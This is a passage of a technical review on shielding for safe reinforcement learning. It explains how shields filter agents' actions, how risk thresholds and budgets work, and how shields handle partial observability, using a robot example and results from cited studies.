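Pre-shields leave the final decision to the agent, but they need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shields work with any algorithm because they overwrite the action, but they can confuse a learning agent. Suppose the robot in the Bay chooses to cross, and the shield makes it go back instead. If the algorithm records the result as a consequence of crossing, the robot learns that crossing leads to the Yard. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore recommend assigning the reward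 to the action the agent actually carried out.

A post-shield can also slow down exploration by overriding the agent too often. To limit the slowdown, it can choose a replacement similar to the original action, or the next action in the agent's ranking.

A learning algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes still converges with either kind of shield, provided that the shield does not change, because the shield and the environment together behave like another Markov decision process.

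### From supervisory control to reinforcement learning

The idea of filtering another controller's actions predates its use in machine learning. Koenighofer and colleagues relate it to supervisory control theory, which studies how a high-level controller can disable some actions of the controllers below it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the simplex architecture, in which a dependable safety controller supervises an unreliable one. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis, which automatically computes a shield from a logical specification. They designed it for reactive systems, which continually respond to inputs from their surroundings.

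Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The designer writes the safety requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for conditions on sequences of states, and software computes a controller that provably enforces them. Georgescu and colleagues explain that the software typically solves a game between the agent and its environment on a simplified model, and the shield keeps the agent in the states from which it can win. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues note in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the 2018 method works only with discrete states and actions because computing the shield takes so much computation.

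Koenighofer and colleagues demonstrate the approach with a drone that delivers packages on a grid. It has to avoid buildings and a second drone, and the shield is designed as if the second drone were trying to hit it. The agent received a reward for each delivery, a penalty for each collision and a small penalty for each step. In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but only after many collisions. The shielded agent had no collisions and learned much faster.

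Avoiding the second drone was the hardest part of this task, and the shield did it for the agent. A shield may also slow learning, because an agent can learn something useful from visiting unsafe states.

More recent experiments use MiniGrid, a popular library of simple grid worlds for reinforcement learning. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, added slippery floors and other moving agents to the library, along with software that translates each world into a model and computes a pre-shield from it. They tested two worlds, comparing shielded agents with unshielded ones that used a standard version of the same learning algorithm. In both worlds, agents earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a failure. The results are averages over five runs:

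| World | What the shield allows | Shielded agents | Unshielded agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slippery path beside lava | Actions with at most a 1% risk of ever reaching the lava, or at most 0.1% in a stricter version | High reward early in training, few falls into the lava | Reasonable reward, but falls continued throughout training |
| A patrolling opponent that can catch the agent | Only actions that carry no risk, whatever the opponent does | Quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent | Low reward, and the number of captures kept rising |

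The unshielded agents also received a penalty for every failure, so the comparison shows that a penalty was not enough to make them safe within the training period. Pranger and Könighofer did not compare shields with other safety methods. Their software derives each model from the world itself, so the model always matches the world, and the results are little evidence of how shields perform with faulty models. The software also has to list every state, which limits it to small worlds.

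### Replacement actions that make progress

A post-shield often has several safe replacements to choose from. The simplest approach is to use a fixed backup policy, such as braking to a halt. Model predictive shielding, a method for machines that move continuously, uses such a policy to avoid computing the whole safe set. It simulates the proposed action, then the backup policy from the resulting state for a limited number of steps. If the backup policy brings the agent safely to rest, the state is recoverable and the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over immediately.

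The recoverable states form one of the smaller sets described above, because the backup policy always keeps the agent inside them. The shield is therefore safe but not maximally permissive. If the backup policy is to brake, for example, the shield blocks actions that lead to states where braking would fail, even though swerving may succeed there.

A fixed backup policy also does not depend on the agent's task. If an obstacle blocks the way to the goal, the agent may repeatedly propose driving straight on and then brake. Banerjee and colleagues use recovery regret to measure the expected reward that the agent loses by following the backup policy instead of taking the best possible action.

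Their method, dynamic model predictive shielding, reduces this regret by planning the replacement. When the shield rejects an action in state s₀, a planner looks for the sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ that maximises

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

subject to the condition that every state from s₀ to sₙ is recoverable. Here r is the reward for a single step, γ is a discount factor below 1, and Q is the agent's own learned estimate of the reward it will collect after the plan ends. The agent carries out the first action, then proposes its next one as usual. If the planner finds no acceptable sequence, the backup policy takes over, so the agent's safety does not depend on the planner's success.

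Each intervention also trains the agent. It receives a large penalty for the rejected action and an ordinary reward for the planned one, so it gradually learns to propose safe actions that also make progress. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and with enough computation, the recovery regret shrinks at least in proportion to γⁿ as the planning horizon grows.

The tests covered 13 simulated control tasks, with five runs each and a planner that looked five steps ahead. Eight of the tasks had moving obstacles, such as rotating circular walls around the goal, each with a small opening. In those eight, the shield intervened an average of about 21 times per run, compared with about 90 with a fixed backup policy. In one of the hardest tasks, which had two thick walls, it intervened 24 times with the planner and 240 with the fixed policy. The agent with the planner earned a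 total reward of 13.0 in that task, compared with −0.9 for the agent with the fixed policy. The fixed policy kept pushing the agent back outside the first wall, and by the end of training the agent still could not get through in most runs.

Three algorithms that build safety into the training objective, through penalties or limits on violations, did worse. They still violated the safety requirement in most of the tasks with moving obstacles and earned a positive reward in none of them. Because of the penalties, they learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

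The planner needs an exact model in which every action has only one outcome. It also took about 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened, and a car moving at 20 m/s covers 8 m in that time. Faster code would reduce the delay.

### Safe but never finished

Even a good replacement action cannot guarantee that the agent reaches its goal. Suppose engineers close the Tunnel, so the robot can only leave the Yard by the short way. The unsafe region is still the Edge and the Fall. The shield lets the robot enter the Bay, blocks it from crossing, and makes it go back to the Yard, where its only option is to enter the Bay again. The robot stays safe but goes back and forth forever without delivering anything.

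The shield is working correctly, because no policy can now reach the Depot without risking a fall. But the robot can also fail to reach the Depot when the Tunnel is open. If it always prefers the short way, the shield will not send it through the Tunnel. A learning agent that occasionally tries a random action will eventually discover the Tunnel, but random actions cannot help when there is no safe route.

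This limitation comes from the difference between safety and liveness properties. "Never fall" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a definite moment, and the shield can intervene before it. "Eventually reach the Depot" is a liveness property, which no finite run violates because a robot that has not arrived may still arrive later. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield that enforces liveness therefore has no obvious moment to intervene, since the agent might have reached the goal without help.

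A shield can at least keep an agent out of dead ends, which are states from which it can't reach its goal. For example, it could stop a drone from draining its battery before reaching its destination. But a shield that blocks dead ends as well as unsafe states depends on the goal.

#### Planning for the goal and the shield together

Another solution is to give the planner both requirements from the start. *Shielded FOND*, by Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, requires the planner to find a policy that reaches the goal while a condition φ stays true throughout every run. FOND means "fully observable nondeterministic" planning. The condition may refer to the past, as in "the robot does not leave a room until it has cleaned it". With the Tunnel closed, no such policy exists for the robot in the Yard. A planner that can establish this can report it to the engineers instead of sending the robot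 back and forth.

Bonassi and colleagues compared three ways of expressing the problem for an ordinary planner. They used 56 problems about cleaning rooms, stacking blocks and delivering coffee, with a limit of 15 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each:

| How the planner handles φ | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| It treats "φ was always true" as part of the goal | 31 |
| It forbids all further actions once φ is false | 52 |
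| It forbids any action that could make φ false | 47 |

The first method wastes time on runs that have already violated φ. The third is closest to the shield rule, but it checks each action against φ rather than the unsafe region, so the planner's search has to find the states from which a violation is unavoidable. The third method explored the fewest states on average, but it could add more than 17,000 logical rules to a problem, while the second added about 41. Checking those rules took more time than the smaller search saved.

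A planner that handles both requirements needs a model of the whole task, while a shield needs a model of only the parts that affect safety. The planner's policy also serves a single goal, whereas one shield can protect any number of agents with different goals.

#### Repairing the specification

Georgescu and colleagues compute the shield from a specification that includes progress. Its assumptions describe how the environment will behave, and its guarantees state what the agent must achieve, including conditions that must become true repeatedly. The shield keeps the agent in states from which it can still meet all the guarantees. The researchers prove that, as long as the assumptions hold, progress remains possible from every state the agent visits, but the shield does not force the agent to make that progress.

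Their method also detects when no controller can meet a specification. In one of their examples, a pump has to keep a mine from flooding, but it must stay off when methane is present to avoid an explosion. The designers also want high water to clear eventually. No controller can guarantee this if methane might stay forever, so the researchers added an assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. A similar assumption for the robot would be that the Tunnel keeps reopening for long enough to let it through. The robot could then wait safely in the Yard and the Bay until the next opening.

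If the environment violates an assumption during operation, the software weakens the assumptions in the specification to match what happened. If no controller can then meet all the guarantees, it weakens those too. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine had to reach divers at various depths without running out of oxygen. When the researchers made the oxygen run out faster than the specification assumed, the software kept the oxygen requirement and dropped only the depths that the submarine could no longer reach safely. Someone still has to decide which guarantees the software may weaken, since a mine operator would not want it to drop the rule about methane.

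### Editing the actions

*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "shielding" for a different approach. The method changes the actions in advance to make an unwanted outcome impossible, instead of filtering them while the agent runs. It gives a classical planner the unwanted outcome as its goal. If the planner finds a plan, the system has a flaw, and the method edits the actions until no plan remains.

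One example is an approval workflow in which an application should never be both approved and escalated for further review. The planner finds a plan that breaks this rule by submitting the application, escalating it and then approving it directly. One possible repair is to require that a client be marked as safe before direct approval. Another is to change the escalation step so that it no longer marks the application as escalated.

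The software can add a precondition to an action, remove an effect that makes a fact true, or add an effect that makes a fact false. In its planning model, where preconditions can only require facts to be true, none of these edits can create a new route to the unwanted outcome, whereas a manual repair may introduce a flaw elsewhere in the system.

Pozanco and colleagues tested several methods on 90 planning tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The simplest method chooses one fact that the unwanted outcome requires and removes it from the effects of every action that produces it. It solved all 90 tasks, but on one set of artificial tasks it made 47.8% more edits than necessary on average. A breadth-first search, which finds the fewest possible edits if it finishes, solved 42. Another method computes the fewest edits that block up to 100 known plans. It solved 49, and in other cases it ran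 out of time or left some plan unblocked.

A repair that makes few edits can still disable useful actions. In the approval workflow, each of the two facts comes from only one action, so the simplest method could just as easily remove approval. That would prevent the unwanted outcome, but the workflow could never approve anyone. In a block-stacking task, one edit let the agent use an action only if a block was on top of itself, which disabled the action completely. Designers can prevent some of these repairs by restricting which edits the software may make.

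A shield is more selective than the edits because it blocks an action only in states where that action is dangerous. In the workflow, it would block direct approval only for applications that someone had already escalated. Requiring every client to be marked as safe also holds up applications that nobody has escalated. A shield works from any safe state, while the edits rule out only plans that begin in the initial state the designer specified.

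Editing the model removes the need to monitor the system afterwards, but the real system has to change to match. This is easy for a workflow, because the company can adopt the new rules. How easy it is for a robot depends on the edit. The robot's software can enforce a new precondition for crossing the Bay, but removing the Edge from the outcomes of crossing would make the model wrong unless engineers also built a railing.

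## Accepting a bounded risk

The strict definition is of little use when almost every action carries some risk. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that every move in the Yard, the Bay and the Tunnel has a 1% chance of sending the robot straight into the Fall. Then every state except the Depot is unsafe. The Tunnel gets the same label as the Edge, even though a robot in the Tunnel nearly always arrives and a robot at the Edge always falls.

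### The lowest achievable risk

A planner whose model includes probabilities can replace the label with a number. Let V(s) now be the lowest probability of ever reaching the failure set that any policy achieves from state s. It is 1 in a failure state. For every other state,

V(s) = min over a in A(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. This is the update for finite models with an average over the outcomes in place of the worst outcome. Value iteration again starts from 0 in every state outside the failure set, and after k rounds it has found the lowest probability of failing within k moves. For the slippery floor, leaving out delays in the Tunnel, the rounds are:

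| State | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0% | 0% | 0% | Stay |
| Tunnel | 1% | 1% | 1% | Drive on |
| Yard | 1% | 1.99% | 1.99% | Go long |
| Bay | 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | Go back |
| Edge | 100% | 100% | 100% | Slide |
| Fall | 100% | 100% | 100% | Stay |

A fourth round changes nothing. From the Bay, going back and taking the Tunnel carries a risk of 2.97%, while crossing carries 10.9%. Moving back and forth between the Yard and the Bay was safe on a dry floor but is now the worst plan, because a robot that never stops moving is certain to fall eventually.

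A risk threshold δ maps each state as acceptable or unacceptable. A state s is acceptable if V(s) is at most δ, which means some policy keeps the total risk from s within δ. With a threshold of 5%, only the Edge and the Fall are unacceptable, and with 2% the Bay is too. With δ = 0, the map is the same as the strict one. But an agent can stay in acceptable states and still take far more total risk than δ, because the risks it takes at each step add up.

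### Small risks accumulate

On the original floor, a crossing ends in a fall with probability 0.1 and everything else is harmless. Suppose the robot crosses on ten separate deliveries, and engineers return it to the Yard after each one, whether or not it fell. The chance of at least one fall is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A rule that accepts any action with a risk of at most 10% would accept all ten crossings. To keep the total risk at 5%, each crossing could carry only about 0.5%. The robot's state in the Bay is the same on the tenth delivery as on the first, so a rule based on that state alone cannot account for earlier crossings.

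### Limiting risk step by step

Many probabilistic shields judge each action separately. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes one that calculates each available action's risk of failure within the next k steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set margin. Because the limit is relative, the safest action is always allowed, even when every action is dangerous. The shield can calculate these risks while a robot drives down a corridor, so that the results are ready at the next junction.

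The number of steps k has to be large enough to show differences in risk between actions. On the slippery floor, crossing and going back from the Bay both carry a 1% risk within one move, so a shield with k = 1 would treat them alike. Within two moves, the risk is 10.9% for crossing and 1.99% for going back. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a k larger than the number of steps between two decisions, but they acknowledge that the agent may still reach a state where every action carries a high risk.

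They tested the shield on a two-player version of the game Snake. Agents performed better during training with the shield in every case. In most experiments, however, the policies they learned behaved less safely without the shield than those of agents trained without one. Penalizing blocked actions did not solve the problem, which suggests that an agent trained with a shield needs to keep it afterwards.

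Step-wise shields are still in use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one that ignores the risk an agent took before reaching its current state, to keep the computation manageable.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use a small example to show why such shields do not bound the total risk. An agent passes through three states in a row. In each of the first two, it can choose a careful action, which always leads to the next state, or a risky one, which fails with probability 0.1. In the last state, its only action fails with probability 0.1. The threshold is 20%:

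| First choice | Second choice | Total risk | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10% | Yes |
| Risky | Careful | 19% | Yes |
| Careful | Risky | 19% | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 27.1% | No |

In both places, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. A shield that uses only this increase must treat the two choices alike. Allowing both means the agent can exceed the threshold, while blocking both rules out two acceptable policies. A shield that also records the first choice can do better by allowing the second risky action only if the agent did not take the first.

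Relative limits can be too loose or too strict even in a single step. Suppose a shield tolerates up to twice the lowest achievable risk. If the threshold and the lowest achievable risk are both 40%, the shield allows an action with a risk of 80%. If the lowest achievable risk is zero, it blocks every action that carries any risk.

A designer can restore a bound on the total risk by making the limits shrink over time. *RECREG* (2026) assumes a backup policy that keeps the risk from every starting state within ε. At step t, the shield lets the agent take its chosen action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is within a limit εₜ. If the limits for all steps add up to at most ε, the total risk is also at most ε. The proof is based on the last step at which the shield allowed the agent's choice. The risk from then on is within that step's limit, and the risk of having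 failed earlier is at most the sum of the earlier limits.

For a total risk of 5%, the per-step limits could be 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, halving at each step. By the tenth step the limit would be about 0.005%, so the shield would block an agent that needed to take its one risk late, even if it had taken no risk before.

### Two branches and one threshold

Remembering past choices is enough for the three states in a row, at least if the agent does not choose at random. Heck and colleagues prove that it is not enough in general, because for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield can both keep every agent's total risk within the threshold and leave every safe policy unchanged. A policy is safe here if its total risk from the start is within the threshold.

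Their example has a threshold of 50%. From the start, chance takes the agent to the left or to the right, with probability 0.5 each. On either side it can choose a harmless action, which never fails, or a fatal one, which always does:

| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Total risk | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0% | Yes |
| Fatal | Harmless | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50% | Yes |
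| Harmless | Fatal | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 50% | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 100% | No |

Suppose the agent goes left and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a safe policy, because the agent might have chosen the harmless action on the right. To leave every safe policy untouched, the shield therefore has to allow the fatal action on the left and, by the same reasoning, on the right. An agent that chooses the fatal action on both sides then fails every time.

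Giving the shield more memory does not help, because the missing information is about a branch that never happened. The shield could calculate the total risk if it had the agent's whole policy in advance, but it has to work with any agent. The strict shield avoids this problem because its threshold is zero, so any risk on the left exceeds it, whatever the agent would have done on the right.

Heck and colleagues extend the proof to other thresholds by adding a random first step. For a threshold of 10%, for example, this step could lead to the two branches with probability 0.2 and to a harmless end otherwise. The total risk is then at most 10% exactly when the risk in the two branches is at most 50%.

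The example also shows that a threshold on total risk can permit an action that is certain to fail, as long as the agent rarely gets the opportunity to take it. A designer who finds this unacceptable can also limit the risk of each action, but this rules out some policies that meet the overall threshold.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since a shield cannot observe the other branches, it has to assume something about them. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken:

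incurred risk = Σ pₖ ( Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ) )

Here sₖ is the k-th state on the agent's path, aₖ is its action there, and Q(sₖ, aₖ) is the lowest achievable risk after that action. The factor pₖ is the probability of reaching that point by the same path. The sum includes a term for the action the agent is now proposing. The shield allows the action if the sum is at most δ − V(s₀), the difference between the threshold and the lowest achievable risk at the start. Otherwise it allows only the safest actions.

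In the example with three states in a row, this allowance is 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points. A risky first choice uses 9 of them. The agent reaches the next state with probability 0.9, so a second risky choice would use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points. Only 1 point is left, so the shield blocks that choice. If the first choice is careful, the shield allows a risky second choice.

With the two branches, the allowance is 50 points. The fatal action on the left uses 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the shield allows it, and the same applies to the fatal action on the right. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee that the threshold is met. It guarantees only that, for any one path, some safe policy could have made the same choices.

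The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in the other branches. It starts from the highest risk any policy could produce and adds up how much the agent's choices have reduced it. Once these reductions bring the worst case within the threshold, the shield allows risky actions.

In the example with three states in a row, the worst-case risk is 27.1%, which is 7.1 points above the threshold. A careful first choice lowers it to 19%, so the pessimistic shield then allows the risky second choice. The shield blocks a risky first choice, although the agent could have followed it with a careful one and stayed at 19%. In the example with two branches, it blocks the fatal action on both. The shield guarantees that the risk stays within the threshold, and it blocks an action only if some policy above the threshold would have made the same choices so far.

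### Shields that use the whole allowance

The pessimistic shield is more cautious than it needs to be for the two branches. A shield could allow the fatal action on the left and always block it on the right while keeping the total risk at most 50%. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning it keeps every agent within the threshold and allowing any additional policy would break that guarantee.

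A model usually has many saturated shields. One shield could allow the fatal action only on the right. Another could let an agent that chooses at random take it with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Choosing between them means deciding in advance how much risk the agent may take on each side.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof does not give a general way to compute one. Instead, they build shields step by step from a log of an agent's choices. The first shield permits only the safest actions. The software then takes each logged choice, and the history that led to it, and calculates the highest total risk that any agent could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. If that risk is within the threshold, the software adds the choice to the shield. The order of the log matters because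 early choices may use up the permitted risk before more useful ones appear. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one.

An online version of the shield learns while the agent runs. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and may allow it from the next run onwards. Updating the shield during a run would be dangerous, because the shield has to divide the allowed risk between the branches before it is known which one the agent will take. If the shield were updated after the agent went left, none of the allowed risk would have been used yet, so it would permit the fatal action immediately. The same would happen if the agent went right.

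### How the shields compare in tests

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a battery-powered device that serves requests. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. In all of them, some policy could avoid failure completely from the start. The table gives results for an agent that ignored safety, with a threshold of 20%. Each cell shows the probability of failure and the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed:

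| Shield | Small drone task | Large drone task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0%, all allowed | 91.2%, all allowed |
| Strict | 0%, 20.7% allowed | 0%, 16.0% allowed |
| Step-wise, fixed margin | 24.0%, all allowed | 13.9%, 91.5% allowed |
| Optimistic | 24.2%, all allowed | 58.6%, 96.7% allowed |
| Pessimistic | 0%, 20.7% allowed | 0%, 16.0% allowed |
| Built from a log | 20.0%, 65.6% allowed | 20.0%, 74.3% allowed |
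| Built online | 16.0%, 53.8% allowed | 19.7%, 73.3% allowed |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4%, 23.9% allowed | 0%, 16.0% allowed |

The researchers estimated the figures for the optimistic and online shields from simulated runs of 50 steps, which may miss later failures.

The pessimistic shield's guarantee was of little practical use because the shield allowed hardly any more actions than the strict one. The shields built from a log kept the same guarantee and allowed three to five times as many actions in these two tasks. The step-wise shield did better still on the large drone task, but it stayed within the threshold only by luck. In the battery task, it let the same kind of agent fail 47.9% of the time with a threshold of 1%.

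The built shields also interfered with agents that needed no help. Without a shield, a cautious agent failed on the small drone task only 1.4% of the time, far below the 20% threshold, yet the shield built from a log blocked about 14% of its actions. On the same task, an agent that chose actions at random did no better with that shield than with the strict one, probably because it seldom repeated a history from the log.

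A shield without memory makes the same decision in a given state regardless of how the agent got there, so it needs less data. In the battery task, shields without memory sometimes allowed more actions than shields with memory. For example, with the random agent and a threshold of 20%, the shield without memory allowed every action, while the one with memory allowed 84.1%. On the drone tasks, memory usually made more difference for the agents that did not act at random.

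The shields built from a log used a million recorded steps, although most were close to their final form after 40,000. Calculating V took less than a second for each model. The online shield, the slowest, made at least 700 decisions per second, and no shield needed more than 500 MB of memory. These requirements are manageable, but the models are small, and the log has to cover the histories the agent will encounter.

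### Making the remaining risk part of the state

A fixed list of forbidden states is not enough when there is a risk threshold, because whether an action is acceptable also depends on the agent's earlier choices. In the second of the three states in a row, for example, the risky action is acceptable only if the agent chose the careful action in the first.

A planner can record the relevant part of the history as a single number. *ProSh* (2025) pairs each state with a budget for the expected cost that the agent may still incur. If the cost is simply the probability of failure, a state s with budget y is acceptable if V(s) ≤ y. After an action, the planner gives each possible outcome s′ its own budget y(s′), subject to two conditions:

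Σ P(s′ | s, a) y(s′) ≤ y, and y(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every s′

The first keeps the average within the old budget, and the second makes sure that some policy can meet each new one.

In the example, the agent starts with a budget of 20%. If it takes a careful action first, it reaches the next state with the full 20%, which is enough for the risky action there, since that needs 19%. If it takes the risky action first, the failure outcome needs a budget of 100%, so the budget y for the next state must satisfy 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × y ≤ 20%. This limits y to at most 11.1%, which is enough for the careful action, which needs 10%, but not for the risky one.

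The agent has to divide its 50% risk allowance between the two branches before it knows which way it will go. It can assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right, which makes the fatal action acceptable only on the left. This choice supplies the information that an ordinary shield lacks. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the division part of each action and extends the method to models whose probabilities are uncertain.

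Le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also enlarge the state and prove that their shield keeps the agent safe with the required probability during and after training. They assume a known model of everything relevant to safety. *ProSh* is designed to work without a known model, and its versions of the two conditions hold only approximately.

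The table of V is still a global representation, which the planner can compare with whatever budget the agent has left.

Designers still have to decide when the budget renews. If the robot gets a new 5% for every delivery, the chance of at least one fall in ten deliveries can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the 5% has to cover all ten, the robot must carry what remains from one delivery to the next, and it may have to avoid a crossing on the tenth that it could have made on the first.

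## Uncertainty about the state and the model

A planner that puts the risk in the Bay at 2.97% assumes that the robot is in the Bay and that each move on the slippery floor causes a fall exactly 1% of the time. In practice, the sensors may not show where the robot is, and engineers can only estimate the probabilities from a limited number of trials. The planner can account for uncertainty about the state by working with the set of states the agent may be in, and for uncertainty about the probabilities by working with a set of models that fit the data.

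### States the agent may be in

The belief support is the set of all states that the agent may be in, given its actions and observations so far. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, compute shields from it. If the support is B, the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : a may lead from some s in B to s′, and z is a possible observation in s′ }

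In one test task, a robot on a grid moves one cell or sometimes two, and it can sense only whether its cell is ordinary, a trap or the exit. If it starts in column 3 and moves right, it may be in column 4 or column 5. If column 5 holds a trap and the robot observes an ordinary cell, it must be in column 4.

Under the strict definition of safety, an action must be safe for every state in the support, however unlikely, because any of them may be the true one. This can rule out every action even when each state is safe by itself. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, model an aircraft that steers along a taxiway and never stops moving. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Leaving out small steering errors, two of its states work like this:

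| Action | Near the left edge, pointing left | Near the right edge, pointing right |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Fails | Straightens out |
| Go straight | Fails | Fails |
| Turn right | Straightens out | Fails |

Each state is safe on its own, because one turn straightens the aircraft and it can then follow the edge. But if the support contains both states, every action may fail, so the support is unsafe. An aircraft that could stop and look again would be safe in the same position.

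Planners therefore have to classify supports instead of single states. A support counts as a failure if it contains a failure state. Backward propagation then works as before, and the next observation determines which support follows an action.

A shield that checks each state in the support separately can miss danger. Suppose the aircraft knows its position but is about to enter fog, where it could end up in either of the two states above without knowing which. The shield would let it enter because each state is safe on its own. Once inside, the aircraft would have no action that is safe in both, so a shield that classifies whole supports would keep it out of the fog.

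Carr and colleagues' method requires knowledge of which transitions and observations are possible, but not of their probabilities. If the model omits a possible transition, the true state may be missing from the support, and the shield can then allow a fatal action.

### Dividing a model that is too large

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports. The six states of the Yard and Bay give 63, and the 65 states of an 8 × 8 version of the trap grid give about 3.7 × 10¹⁹. Good sensors reduce the number that can occur, because every state in a support must be able to produce the latest observation. They help little in the trap grid, where nearly all the cells look the same.

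Carr and colleagues divide the model into overlapping pieces, such as the four quarters of the grid, and compute a shield for each. Each piece also contains the cells just outside its border, so that its shield can block a move into a trap on the other side. While the robot runs, the software splits the current support among the pieces. Each shield determines which actions are allowed for its part of the support, and the robot may take only actions that all the shields allow.

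The computing times for the trap grid were:

| Grid | One shield for the whole model | Shields for the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 598 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 16 × 16 | 6,314 seconds | 1,504 seconds |
| 20 × 20 | Over 100,000 seconds | 1,605 seconds |

In the three tasks where Carr and colleagues' reported sizes allow a comparison, the largest model they solved in pieces had between 1.6 and 5 times as many states as the largest they solved whole. This is a smaller gain than they claim, which is that their method handles models a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

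In the learning experiments, agents without a shield violated the safety rule 3,153 times on average during training, while agents with a single or divided shield never did. Dividing the shield made learning somewhat harder, as 75% of runs succeeded during training, compared with 90% with the single shield. Both reached 95% after training.

The proof for the divided shield guarantees that no allowed action enters a failure state, but not that the agent will always have an allowed action. In each piece, the states beyond the border count as places where the agent could stay forever. Suppose a designer put the Edge and the Fall in a piece of their own. The shield for the rest of the model would allow the robot to cross to the Edge, because the Edge is not a failure state and the slide that follows belongs to the other piece. On the Edge, the robot would have no allowed action. A similar problem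 arises if the two dangerous aircraft states belong to different pieces. One shield would allow only a right turn and the other only a left turn, so the two shields would have no allowed action in common.

### From a camera image to a set of states

The update for belief supports needs a list of the observations that each state can produce. Nobody can write such a list for camera images. Scarbro and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a neural network's single best guess into a set of guesses. The standard version has four steps:

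1. Engineers collect calibration images, which the network has not seen in training, and record the true state for each.
2. For each image, they note the probability that the network assigned to the true state.
3. They choose a cutoff that most of these probabilities reach.
4. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability reaches the cutoff.

With 99 calibration images and a desired coverage of 95%, the cutoff is the fifth-lowest probability. If a new image comes from the same source, its probability for the true state is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cutoff in only five of them, so

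P( the set contains the true state ) ≥ 0.95

This works even if the network is poor, but a poor network produces larger sets.

The conformal shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. An action is acceptable in a state if the lowest achievable risk of failure within the next few steps is at most a limit λ. The researchers compute these risks from a model of how the aircraft moves, so they don't need to model the camera.

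#### The taxiing study

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield in a simulation, using a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot4, in place of the aircraft. They placed it at random points on a taxiway and collected 5,500 images, using 60% to train the network, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. The network had to recognise 15 states, each combining one of five ranges of distance from the centreline with one of three ranges of heading. The shield looked five steps ahead, and the researchers tried coverages of 95%, 99% and 99.5% with risk limits of 30%, 20% and 10%.

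The researchers recorded how often each true state produced each set in the test images, then used these frequencies to calculate failure probabilities for runs of up to 30 steps. They did not measure failures by driving the robot. They compared the results with those for a shield that used only the network's best guess.

The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure, and at 95% coverage it also made the aircraft more likely to complete the run. At higher coverage, the sets grew and more often left no allowed action, which ended the run. The aircraft then completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield, which always allowed at least one action. These early endings caused part of the drop in failures at high coverage, since a stopped aircraft cannot leave the taxiway.

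#### A guarantee for one step

A coverage of 95% applies to a single image. If errors on different images were independent, the chance that all the sets in a 30-step run contain the true state would be:

| Coverage for each image | Chance for all 30 images |
|---|---|
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.5% | 86% |

Even a perfect camera would not remove the problem, because the accepted risks add up. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if the shield always knows the state and the agent always has an allowed action, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

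1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 10% and 30 steps, this limit is 96%. In one example, the risk reaches the limit exactly, so a tighter limit would require knowing more about the model.

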